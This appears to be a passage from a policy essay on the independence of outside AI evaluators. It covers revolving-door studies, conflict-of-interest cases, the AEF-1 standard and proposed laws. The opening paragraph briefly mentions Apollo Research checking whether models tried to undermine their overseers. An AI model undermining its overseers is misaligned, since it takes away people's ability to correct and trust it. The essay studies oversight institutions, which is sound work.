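This is a critic's prediction about work still under way, but the reasoning is sound if the scope stays as narrow as Meinke described. Apollo is supposed to assess claims that models have not tried to undermine their overseers in training, in testing or in use inside the company. One clear example from any of these settings would refute such a claim. Finding nothing in one part of one model's training would be weak evidence about the rest of that training, and almost no evidence about how other models behave when employees use them. A narrow assessment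 could therefore still turn up something embarrassing for OpenAI, but a clean result would give outsiders little reassurance.

So a report that finds no problem might be the most misleading outcome. Even if Apollo described every limit on its work, journalists could still write headlines saying that an independent evaluator had found no sign of sabotage. Some coverage of METR's November assessment similarly did not mention the redactions. A list of unanswered questions is unlikely to reach most readers unless it appears in the report's first paragraph, beside the conclusion.

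Meinke's complaint is some evidence that Apollo will criticise OpenAI while its access is still under negotiation. Chen was probably right that the complaint put pressure on the company, but publicity is one of the few forms of pressure available to an evaluator without legal powers. Another is to leave. Faisal reports that OpenAI has resisted government-led oversight on the grounds that the US government lacks the expertise and that companies can stay safe by hosting outside evaluators. An evaluator who left and explained why would weaken that argument, even though OpenAI would still have three other evaluators.

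## Evaluators and critics who are hired by those they judge

An evaluator who argues with an AI company over access one year may apply for a job there the next. This movement of staff between overseers and the organisations they oversee is known as the revolving door. One prediction is that overseers who want a job will go easy on the company, and the other is that they will be strict, because finding faults shows they are good at the work. Economists have tested both predictions on patent examiners, credit rating analysts and government lawyers.

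### Patent examiners and their future employers

US patent examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent. Most inventors apply through specialised law firms, and many examiners later join one. An examiner typically earns $75,000 to $104,000 after two years, while a patent attorney can start at $160,000. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked about a million applications from 2001 to 2015 to the examiners who decided them and the firms that later hired those examiners.

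Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them, or roughly 8 to 12 more per hundred applications. The lowest estimate adjusts for how lenient each examiner was and how often each firm usually succeeded. Suppose an examiner grants 60% of applications, and a firm wins 60% of its cases before other examiners. If this examiner grants 69% of the firm's applications, neither the examiner's leniency nor the firm's usual success rate explains the extra nine points. The patent office also assigns applications more or less at random within each specialist group, so examiners could not easily pick the best applications from a firm they favoured.

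Examiners were also lenient towards other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, where they could have hoped to find work. The effect on future employers was about 16 percentage points in years of strong job growth and 7 in weak years. Examiners who later left also favoured firms near their old universities, while those who stayed at the patent office did not. Examiners might have favoured a future employer because they admired its work, and applied there for the same reason. But a firm's good work can't explain the preference for firms near their universities, which they had chosen before they judged any applications.

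The extra patents seem to have been weaker, since later patents cited those granted to future employers 21% to 27% less often. This could happen without a corrupt bargain, because an examiner who is about to ask a firm for a job may not want to annoy it.

### Rating analysts and government lawyers

Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, studied analysts who left credit rating agencies to work for companies they had rated. They compared each analyst's ratings with those of other agencies to account for real changes in a company's finances. Before leaving, the analysts gave inflated ratings to their future employers but not to the other companies they rated. The effect was modest, at roughly 10% of a standard deviation, according to Tabakovic and Wollmann.

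The best-known evidence for strictness comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US rules on company accounts. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2015) followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases over misstated accounts between 1990 and 2007. About a third of the lawyers left for private law firms, The New York Times reported. According to IR Magazine, those who joined firms that defend clients against the SEC had been tougher on all three of the study's measures: their cases recovered a larger share of the losses as damages, were more likely to name the chief executive as a defendant, and were more likely to involve criminal proceedings. The study also found some evidence of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

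This study isolates the effect of the future job less well than the other two, because it mainly compares lawyers with one another. The best lawyers may win harsher penalties and also get the best job offers, even if the prospect of an offer never changed how they worked. Hayes (2015), in *Discussion of "The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes"*, examined how the study measured its two main elements, career incentives and the strength of oversight. POGO, a group that monitors the US government, argued that statistics of this kind may miss subtle effects. A lawyer's decision not to open a case might be one such effect. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, judged the research on the SEC's enforcement staff inconclusive.

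### How both predictions can be right

The results may differ because of whom strictness would hurt. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC loses little when an SEC lawyer is tough on another firm's client, and it may want to hire such a tough lawyer. But a patent firm wants its own applications granted, and a company wants a high rating for its own debt.

An overseer can also do better work in general but worse work when judging a likely employer. Patents granted by examiners who eventually left were cited in later patents 6% to 9% more often than their colleagues' patents, apart from those granted to future and prospective employers. Elisabeth Kempf's *The Job Rating Game* (2019) found something similar among analysts who rated complex securities for which investment banks had found buyers. A one-standard-deviation increase in the chance of a job at such a bank was associated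 with ratings that were 38% to 44% more accurate. The banks mainly hired accurate analysts, and optimistic ratings helped an analyst's chances only at banks whose securities the analyst had recently rated.

AI evaluation is more like patent examination and credit rating than work at the SEC, because the company being evaluated may later employ the evaluator. There are also few such employers. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so almost any leading American developer its staff might apply to is one METR has dealt with.

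On the other hand, patent examiners mostly decide alone, with little supervision, while AI evaluators usually work in teams and publish their reasoning. A company that wants to find faults in its models may also be most impressed by an evaluator who has found one. Nobody has yet measured which of these incentives is stronger in AI.

### Moves between companies, evaluators and funders

There seems to be no systematic count of how often people move between AI companies and the organisations that judge them, but people have moved in both directions. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the research centre where METR began, and later became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. Curi reported that, according to a spokesperson, Christiano joined after METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident had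 ended. Curi also reported that an Anthropic employee had recently left for METR. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, came from Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at OpenAI.

Others have gone from evaluators to companies. A 2025 paper on monitoring models' written reasoning listed Tomek Korbak at the UK institute and Mikita Balesni at Apollo Research. Both later joined OpenAI, which dismissed them and a third safety researcher in 2026. People also move from funders to companies and evaluators. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, joined Anthropic in 2025, and Ajeya Cotra went from the same grantmaker to METR. Coefficient Giving requires staff who investigate grants to disclose certain close relationships.

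These examples can't show how common such moves are or whether they changed any evaluation. To find out, someone would need to record where all the evaluators' staff came from, where they went next, and which reports they worked on in between.

Evaluators who used to work for a company do not necessarily favor it. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. Wired had reported that Cunningham, an economist, warned colleagues in a parting message that OpenAI's economic research was at risk of becoming advocacy. Someone who leaves with such concerns might judge the company more strictly, or less impartially.

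A more specific worry is that evaluators will judge their own earlier work. Bak-Coleman gives the example of a consultant whom OpenAI listed as a contributor to the GPT-4o system card and who later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating the same model.

### Job talks during METR's assessment of Anthropic

One evaluator on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic had been in job talks with the company before turning down its offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague review the evaluator's work, in line with its general policy of reducing conflicts of interest where it can and disclosing the rest.

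Bak-Coleman cites the case as evidence of a gap in the AI Evaluator Forum's disclosure rules, which cover current jobs but not job offers. Readers know about the talks only because METR disclosed more than those rules required.

Turning down the offer removed the evaluator's most obvious reason to please Anthropic, though the evaluator may have had that reason until then. A reviewer can check whether a calculation is right or a conclusion too mild, but will find it much harder to notice that an evaluator didn't ask for a document or press an employee on a vague answer. METR could have guarded against this by taking the evaluator off the project during the talks, but its team was already small.

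The assessment, which disclosed how much Anthropic had redacted, shows no obvious sign of leniency. But a single report does not allow the kind of comparison that Tabakovic and Wollmann made with a million applications.

METR can also make company jobs less tempting. Its *Careers* page advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". As a non-profit, though, METR can't offer shares, which have made many employees of AI companies rich.

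### Google and Timnit Gebru

A company can also hire a critic. Google hired the computer scientist Timnit Gebru in 2018, the year she and Joy Buolamwini published a study of commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs, which other companies had made, were wrong about darker-skinned women up to 35% of the time and about lighter-skinned men less than 1% of the time. At Google, Gebru helped lead a team that studied the ethics of AI.

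In November 2020 Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* or take the Google employees' names off it. The paper warned that large language models use a lot of energy, pick up prejudices from the web, and produce text so fluent that people assume the models understand it. Google already used language models in its search engine.

Gebru set conditions for taking her name off the paper and said that if Google would not meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, and objected to an email she had sent to colleagues. Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored recent work on reducing energy use and bias, and that its authors had submitted it for internal review only a day before the deadline. Members of Gebru's team answered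 that reviewers often approved papers on short notice.

Thousands of Google employees and outside researchers signed a letter of protest, and the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for how the episode had made some staff feel. Google dismissed Gebru's co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. The paper came out the following month. Google could not have stopped it by giving orders to its own staff, because two authors worked at the University of Washington.

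Hiring Gebru did not silence her, and she went on to found her own research institute. The effect on less famous colleagues may have been greater. In December 2020 Reuters reported that Google had added an extra review for papers on "sensitive topics" and had asked researchers not to present its technology in a negative light in at least three papers. For one of these, managers told the researchers to "strike a positive tone". When researchers soften a paper after such a request, nobody writes a protest letter, and readers have no earlier draft to compare it with.

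### OpenAI's exit agreements

Critics inside a company can usually speak more freely once they leave, but OpenAI's exit agreements restricted what former employees could say. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which for many employees was most of their wealth. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign, said he had expected to give up about 85% of his family's net worth.

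OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, some of them signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity. His signature doesn't prove that he had read the provision.

Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where the company had made the same promise in return. That July, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of Anthropic's severance agreements had contained similar clauses and had banned signers from mentioning them. He said the company had stopped using these clauses, and that people who had signed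 them were free to say so and to raise safety concerns.

These clauses could have distorted the public debate even if no company ever enforced one. If ten people left a company over its safety practices and nine signed, the public would have heard one complaint and could reasonably have dismissed it as a personal grievance, without knowing that the other nine had agreed to say nothing.

Even after the clauses were removed, former employees who still own shares have a financial reason to stay silent, because they lose money if their criticism lowers the company's value. Employees can refuse shares when they join, and a few people have urged safety staff to do so, but those who refuse would still depend on their salaries.

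OpenAI has since published a policy on raising concerns, which states that its confidentiality agreements do not stop employees from reporting possible legal violations to the authorities. California's SB 53 bars large developers from punishing certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible managers. That list of recipients does not include journalists or outside evaluators.

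### Cooling-off periods, recusal and disclosure

The first argument for letting people move freely between companies and evaluators is that few people can do the work. Former employees also know which records a company keeps and where its safeguards are likely to be weak, whereas an outsider can see a problem without recognising it, as the inspectors at Davis-Besse did. When evaluators join companies, they put people who care about safety where decisions are made. And if Kempf is right, the prospect of a better job makes overseers work harder. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that their results alone don't justify restrictions, which could deter talented people from becoming examiners.

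A cooling-off period is a required gap between working for an overseer and working for the party it oversaw, or the reverse. These rules vary in strictness. When Robert Khuzami, the SEC's enforcement director, joined a law firm in 2013, he could not appear before the agency on behalf of the firm's clients for a year. POGO noted that he could still advise the firm behind the scenes. Since 2004, senior US bank examiners have had to wait a year before taking a paid job with a bank they recently oversaw.

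AI companies replace their leading models every few months, so an evaluator who had to spend a year outside the field would lose touch with the work. Someone choosing a first job might go straight to a company to avoid this. A gap of three to six months on full pay would be less of a burden, although a small non-profit might struggle to afford it. An evaluation organization in California, where METR and many of the companies are based, probably could not enforce such a gap through its employment contracts, because the state voids most agreements that stop people from taking another job.

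The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US accounting law of 2002, temporarily bars an auditing firm from auditing a company if someone who worked on that company's audit becomes its chief executive or a top finance officer within about a year. A similar rule for senior safety jobs at AI companies would give a company that wanted to keep its evaluator a reason not to hire from the evaluator's team. But a company that wanted to get rid of its evaluator could do so by hiring one of the evaluator's staff.

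Recusal, which means stepping aside from one piece of work, is less burdensome. US accounting rules require an auditor who is discussing a job with a client to tell the auditing firm and stop working on the client's audit until the talks are over. Under that rule, METR's evaluator would have stopped work on Anthropic during the talks and could have returned after turning down the offer. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) applies recusal to financial interests but does not specify whether an expected job counts as one.

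The patent study suggests that a rule about job talks would miss much of the problem. Examiners gave at least half as much extra leniency to nearby firms that never hired them as to firms that did, so the hope of a job seems to influence them well before anyone makes an offer. An evaluator can't recuse everyone who might want to work at a leading AI company, because that could be most of its staff.

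Disclosure restricts people least. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant, according to Bak-Coleman. In each report, an AI evaluator could list its team's recent employers and any discussions about new jobs. It could also publish where team members work next. Over time, this would provide the data for a study like Cornaggia and colleagues'.

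US law goes further for rating agencies. When an analyst leaves for a company the analyst helped to rate, the agency must report the move, review the analyst's work on that company from the previous year, and revise the rating if a conflict of interest influenced it. This rule suits a small field, because nobody has to turn down a job or spend a year idle. Evaluators would also write each report knowing that a colleague would review it if they left for the company. The evaluation organization would need to keep its notes, its test results and a record of what it had asked for, since it might no longer have access to the company's systems when it did the review.

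## The AI Evaluator Forum's standard and proposed laws on independence

AI evaluators have no law like the one that makes rating agencies review a departing analyst's work, so some have written their own rules. On 4 December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations, published AEF-1, a standard titled *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to its *Governance*. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) records that METR staff contributed to the standard.

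The evaluators therefore wrote the test that others may use to judge their independence. American accountants also set their own auditing standards until 2002. After the Enron fraud, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and gave that job to a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

### What AEF-1 requires

Section 2.2 of AEF-1, as Bak-Coleman quotes it, bars the company that provides the system from having "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. Section 2.3 requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. Section 2.4 requires them to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the particular evaluation, and lists specific ties, including shareholdings and staff who also work for the company or a direct competitor.

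Taking a fee from the company does not seem to disqualify an evaluator. Transluce wrote its own policy to be consistent with section 2.3, and that policy allows paid evaluations if Transluce discloses the payment and requires the company to disclose it too.

AEF-1 also covers working conditions, which Adan and colleagues summarise. Evaluators should at a minimum be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally to examine its internal workings. They need enough computing power to explore unexpected results and enough time to be thorough. They should also control the evaluation's scope and methods and how they present the results.

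The standard ends with a checklist that evaluators fill in themselves. One question is whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the company or its direct competitors. Readers can compare different evaluators' answers to the same questions. METR published its answers with the *Frontier Risk Report*, and the Forum also counts Transluce and SecureBio among the early adopters. But a completed checklist doesn't mean the company gave the evaluator generous terms. METR completed one, for example, though companies could withdraw from its project without the public knowing.

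### One evaluator with three ties

Suppose Maya works for a non-profit that is testing a company's new model. She left the company's safety team four months ago and has sold her shares in the company. Halfway through the test, the company offers her a job. The non-profit's largest donor invested early in the company and still holds shares in it.

The non-profit passes section 2.2 because the company doesn't control it. The donor might have a lot of influence over the non-profit, but the donor is not the company. Section 2.3 depends on the non-profit's own written policy. Under a policy like Transluce's, Maya would have to report a potential conflict, and managers could take her off the project or check her work more closely. She would have to recuse herself only if she worked for the company or had a significant financial interest in it.

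Under Section 2.4, a cautious evaluator would disclose Maya's old job, her offer and the donor's shares, while one that answered only the specific questions might disclose none of them. The section's general wording, that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", is broad enough to cover all three. But the question about staff covers only simultaneous work, so the non-profit could truthfully answer "no". According to Bak-Coleman, no other specific question would cover a pending offer or a donor's stake.

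METR's conflict-of-interest policy would probably cover the job offer. Under the policy, staff write down every potential conflict in full and imagine publishing the list. They then ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" (as quoted by Bak-Coleman) would have materially less trust in the assessment. The weakness is that METR decides what a reasonable outsider would think. The quoted test also concerns the people working on an assessment, so it would not obviously cover the donor. METR handles donations separately, by refusing them from the companies and their employees.

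### The same case under US audit rules

The SEC uses a similar test for the auditors of public companies. An auditor isn't independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor could not judge impartially. But the SEC can overrule an auditor's judgment of its own independence. It also has specific prohibitions that apply regardless of this test.

Those rules bar a client's former employees from helping to audit any period in which they worked there. If the company was already training the model when Maya left, a comparable rule would keep her off the evaluation. The job offer would also take her off the team until the talks ended, and the auditing standards the PCAOB adopted require the firm to review the work she had already done.

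Audit rules are harder to apply to the donor, because audit firms are paid fees and don't have donors. The SEC bars most business relationships between an auditor and shareholders with significant influence over the client. But a gift is not clearly a business relationship, and an early investor may own too little of the company to have significant influence. The answer would probably depend on whether a reasonable investor would think the auditor could be impartial. Audit rules are therefore much stricter than AEF-1 about Maya herself, but they give less guidance on donations, which fund many AI evaluators.

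Audit rules also let the audited company pay its auditor, an arrangement that worries AI evaluators. Sarbanes-Oxley left it in place but moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors. It also made lead audit partners step aside after five years and stopped auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. The SEC bans audit fees that depend on the result. An audit firm that breaks these rules can be fined, and its client may need a new audit, while an evaluator that ignores AEF-1 risks only its reputation.

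### Bak-Coleman's criticisms of AEF-1

In an essay of 3 December 2026, Bak-Coleman describes AEF-1 as full of loopholes. Bak-Coleman complains that nearly all of the standard's 39 references are about AI, about a third of them to its authors' own work, and that they ignore the large literature on conflicts of interest in other fields. Bak-Coleman also points out that medical journals manage with a conflict policy of about a page. That comparison is a little unfair, because AEF-1's roughly 19 pages also cover access, computing power and methods.

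The essay's first specific criticism is that the checklist misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. This criticism is right about the question on simultaneous employment, because METR could accurately answer "no" despite its evaluator's job talks with Anthropic. The Forum could fix this by asking whether anyone on the team had worked for, advised or discussed a job with the company or a competitor in the past four years.

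Bak-Coleman also objects that section 2.2 forbids control only by the company under evaluation. A competitor could control the evaluator as long as the evaluator disclosed it. The essay's example is Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, in which Anthropic invested in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under section 2.4(3), but section 2.2 would not rule out the arrangement. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

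This criticism also fits the text, though the Goodfire case is less alarming than it first looks. The investment was public when OpenAI chose Goodfire, so OpenAI presumably accepted it. But OpenAI's consent doesn't protect readers of any findings that Goodfire publishes. They would have to consider that one of Goodfire's investors could gain from bad news about OpenAI, and that OpenAI itself is probably a customer. These biases point in opposite directions, but they may not be equally strong. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology take a middle course with the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competing drug's maker may join the discussion but can't vote on the relevant recommendations.

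Another complaint is that AEF-1 is too lenient about ties to family, friends and colleagues. It covers shares held directly by a spouse, a partner in a similar relationship or a dependant, the same relatives covered by the SEC's ban on owning a client's shares. But the SEC's rules on relatives' jobs cover more people, including parents, brothers and sisters, so an auditor whose sister was the client's finance chief could not work on that audit. Neither set of specific rules covers friends, who matter more in AI evaluation because the field is so small. METR has disclosed its staff's social ties to AI companies without such a rule.

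Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't stop the hope of future access from shaping a current evaluation, and that donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Disclosure would help with the second problem, at least for large donors, but it couldn't fix the first, because everyone already knows that any evaluator who needs a company's permission has this incentive.

People involved in the Forum had contacted Bak-Coleman after the first essay, in November, and pointed to AEF-1 as an answer to it. Their best defence is probably the general wording of section 2.4, together with the word "minimum" in the standard's title. That defence works for evaluators who want to be open, but a checklist is most useful with evaluators who would rather not be, and they will answer only the questions on it.

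### The Forum's letter to the companies

AEF-1 applies to evaluators, who can't fix terms that a company refuses to change. In September 2026 the Forum therefore addressed the companies in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. Its more than 100 signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini and the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo.

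The letter is stricter than AEF-1 about business ties. Companies should not own or govern the organisations they embed, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. These conditions could exclude some of the larger firms now entering the field. Accenture, for example, is working with Anthropic on evaluations and also sells services that help its clients use Anthropic's models. Unlike METR, a consultancy like Accenture has the staff to inspect a large company, but it might lose much more than an evaluation contract by publishing a harsh report.

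According to the letter, companies should also embed several evaluators and encourage them to say where they disagree with one another and with the company. Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees, talk to staff one on one, and be able to reach the board directly. OpenAI's pilots give Transluce a direct line to the board, but Apollo Research's list of approved interviewees falls well short of the other two conditions.

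The letter's limits on redactions may be weaker than they look. Companies could remove material only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, and only within a limited time. This is narrower than in METR's November assessment, where METR said Anthropic "had rights to redact any non-public information". But Anthropic said it had removed details that could speed up its competitors, which it could reasonably call critical intellectual property, so most of the same redactions might have been allowed under the Forum's rule.

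The letter also asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, for instance by suing them, and calls for funding that continues after a harsh report. It does not mention not inviting the evaluator back, the simplest form of retaliation.

### Proposals for an auditing profession

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes a more formal system, closer to the one for auditing company accounts. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when moving between auditing and industry in either direction. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

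Its most original idea is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, which show how much an auditor had to take on trust. At the first level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly describe one system. This is about the best that AI evaluators do now. At the second, the auditor sees more private information and looks at the whole organisation. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, which even resident inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant could not do. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

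These labels could help with narrow assessments, such as Apollo Research's at OpenAI, because a headline writer who ignores a page of limitations might still include "level 1 of 4".

The paper also proposes an "auditor of auditors" like the PCAOB. This non-profit could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation under standards approved by the government. Staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Epoch AI are among the dozens of contributors, so some of the people recommending more auditing are employed by organisations that would benefit from it. But they also have the most experience of what goes wrong, and the proposed non-profit would have power over their employers.

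Other proposals focus on funding. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims still rest on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they selected, and proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* examines private bodies that a government would designate to check AI companies. It also tries to separate who pays from who evaluates. Someone must then collect the money, divide it up and decide which organisations qualify for it, and could influence evaluators as much as the companies do now.

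Tech Policy Press takes Germany's technical inspection associations, the TÜV, as a model for AI. They grew out of groups that factory owners formed in the nineteenth century to inspect steam boilers after several had exploded. TÜV inspectors have a good reputation, but paying an inspector to check a product has the same risks in Germany as elsewhere. The French company PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland to check how it made breast implants, and for years PIP filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone. PIP knew about inspections in advance and hid the evidence. TÜV Rheinland said PIP had deceived it too, but a French appeals court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

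### Who controls the machinery

AEF-1 and the auditing proposals mostly assume that the evaluator already has some access. Adan and colleagues begin before that point with a framework called PAAI, for power, access, adequacy and independence. They separate the power to design an evaluation from control of the infrastructure it needs, which includes computers, data, funding and the models. When an evaluator can design the evaluation but doesn't control the infrastructure, they call it "dependent innovation". METR's work inside Anthropic fits fairly well, because METR chose most of its questions and methods but Anthropic controlled almost everything METR needed to answer them.

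The framework also shows that government evaluators can depend on one another. Adan and colleagues examined three joint testing exercises by an international network of public AI safety institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute, the only African member, began by annotating data and later designed tests, but there is no record of it running a model. Its staff received credit as co-authors but might not have been able to repeat the work on their own.

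One of the framework's coding rules is open to question. It treats a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control, because the donor can't withdraw it during the funded period, but treats free computing credits as only partly under its control. The rule is a sensible way to judge whether an evaluator can finish its current project, but it doesn't help much in judging whether the evaluator will get another grant, which is the main concern when donors hold shares in the companies being evaluated.

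### From voluntary pledges to law

The differences between the current rules and proposals are clearest in who controls the evaluator's appointment.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator? | Who pays? | Can the company end access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | The company | Varies, since METR takes no fee and Apollo Research asks for market rates | Yes, and it can work with someone else |
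| California's SB 53 | The company, if it uses one | Left to the company | Yes |
| EU code of practice | The company | Left to the company, though some access must be free | Yes, but it will usually need another evaluator |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The European Commission | The Commission | No, and refusing risks a fine |
| SAFE AI Act, a US discussion draft | The government | Probably the government | No, if the draft becomes law |
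| The bill Anthropic circulated | Probably the company | Probably the company | Probably, unless the final text prevents it |

The White House Accord lets the companies that signed it choose their own evaluators, so OpenAI could present four pilots with quite different terms as fulfilling the same promise.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, to state how far outside evaluators were involved. A company could comply by reporting that it had used none. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI policy in the rest of the United States and abroad.

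The EU's code of practice goes further. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and it calls for independent external evaluation of the models with the most serious risks. A company can skip this if the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception could be important because there are so few evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on who should count as qualified and independent. Companies don't have to sign the code, and Meta declined to when it came out in 2025.

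Article 92 of the AI Act applies whether or not a company has signed up. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can use this power if it lacks the information to judge whether a company is complying, or to investigate serious risks, so Article 92 provides for evaluations in particular cases rather than continuous oversight.

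The US SAFE AI Act would be closer to resident inspection. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block dangerous models. But it is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed.

Anthropic circulated a milder bill in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. Under this bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Without licences, a company would probably be free to choose its evaluator, and lenient evaluators could compete for its business as they did in Gujarat. But licences could keep out new evaluators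 and entrench the few that already exist. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten.

A law that requires the wrong evaluations won't help much. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". A company that passed a weak compulsory audit could cite it in court, or tell a customer that it had met the government's requirements. The Center's companion survey, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), adds that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are supposed to. The Center belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, so this caution comes from an organisation that supports outside evaluation.

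### Protection for researchers nobody invited

Evaluators who never had an agreement with a company have the least to lose from offending it. They can use the public version of a model and publish whatever they find. But a researcher who tests whether a model will help write a computer virus behaves much like a criminal who wants one, so the company's software may close the researcher's account automatically. The terms of use may also forbid the test.

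In October 2024, researchers at a workshop organised by Stanford, MIT and Princeton called for legal protection for outside evaluators, as Princeton CITP reported. Supporters of such safe harbours usually want companies to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and report dangerous flaws responsibly, and not to close their accounts, or at least to give them a fair appeal. The promise about accounts may matter more in practice, because a company can close an account in seconds without going to court.

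US law gives these researchers patchy protection. Since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy against prosecuting good-faith security research under the main computer crime law, but companies can still sue. It is also unclear whether the policy covers researchers who look for racial bias instead of security flaws. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI researchers from the law against bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that their main obstacles were companies' control of their platforms and terms of use, which an exemption would not have changed.

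The EU code of practice contains a fuller promise. Companies that sign it agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against external evaluators for their tests or for what they publish, as long as the evaluators do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data or create a serious danger to the public. However, the company selects these evaluators from applicants, so a researcher it rejects may have no protection.

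*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a safe harbour that evaluators would lose if they ignored established standards of good practice. This would keep people from carrying out an attack and later calling it research. It could also exclude students and journalists who have never heard of the standards, some of whom might find problems that a professional evaluator would miss.

### Capture and political pressure on government evaluators

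Government evaluators would not have to worry about a company cancelling their access, but they would have other people to please. The New York Fed's examiners deferred to the banks even though the law guaranteed their access. Government evaluators might also hope for jobs at AI companies, which pay far more than the civil service.

The PCAOB, the model for an auditor of auditors, has had a serious case of this kind. In 2015 the accounting firm KPMG hired one of the board's inspectors, who brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits the board planned to inspect. Other PCAOB employees later leaked more of this information, and KPMG staff used it to improve their files before the inspections. After learning of the leaks, KPMG dismissed those involved and reported the matter to the authorities. In 2019 it paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over the leaks and over cheating in internal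 exams.

Politicians can also change an evaluator's purpose. The US government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test models for dangers. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave its mission more emphasis on helping American companies compete, a change that did not require a vote in Congress. The centre's staff now have reason to wonder how the department would receive a finding that held back a leading American company. Supporters of the change could reply that elected governments are entitled to set priorities, and that the centre still tests models.

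The pressure could also be hostile. An administration quarrelling with one AI company might welcome a damaging report on it and ignore similar problems at a company it liked. Curi reported that critics have already attacked some private evaluators for their links to effective altruism, and a government that agreed with them could choose its own evaluators for their politics. A company might then have good reason to distrust even a correct finding.

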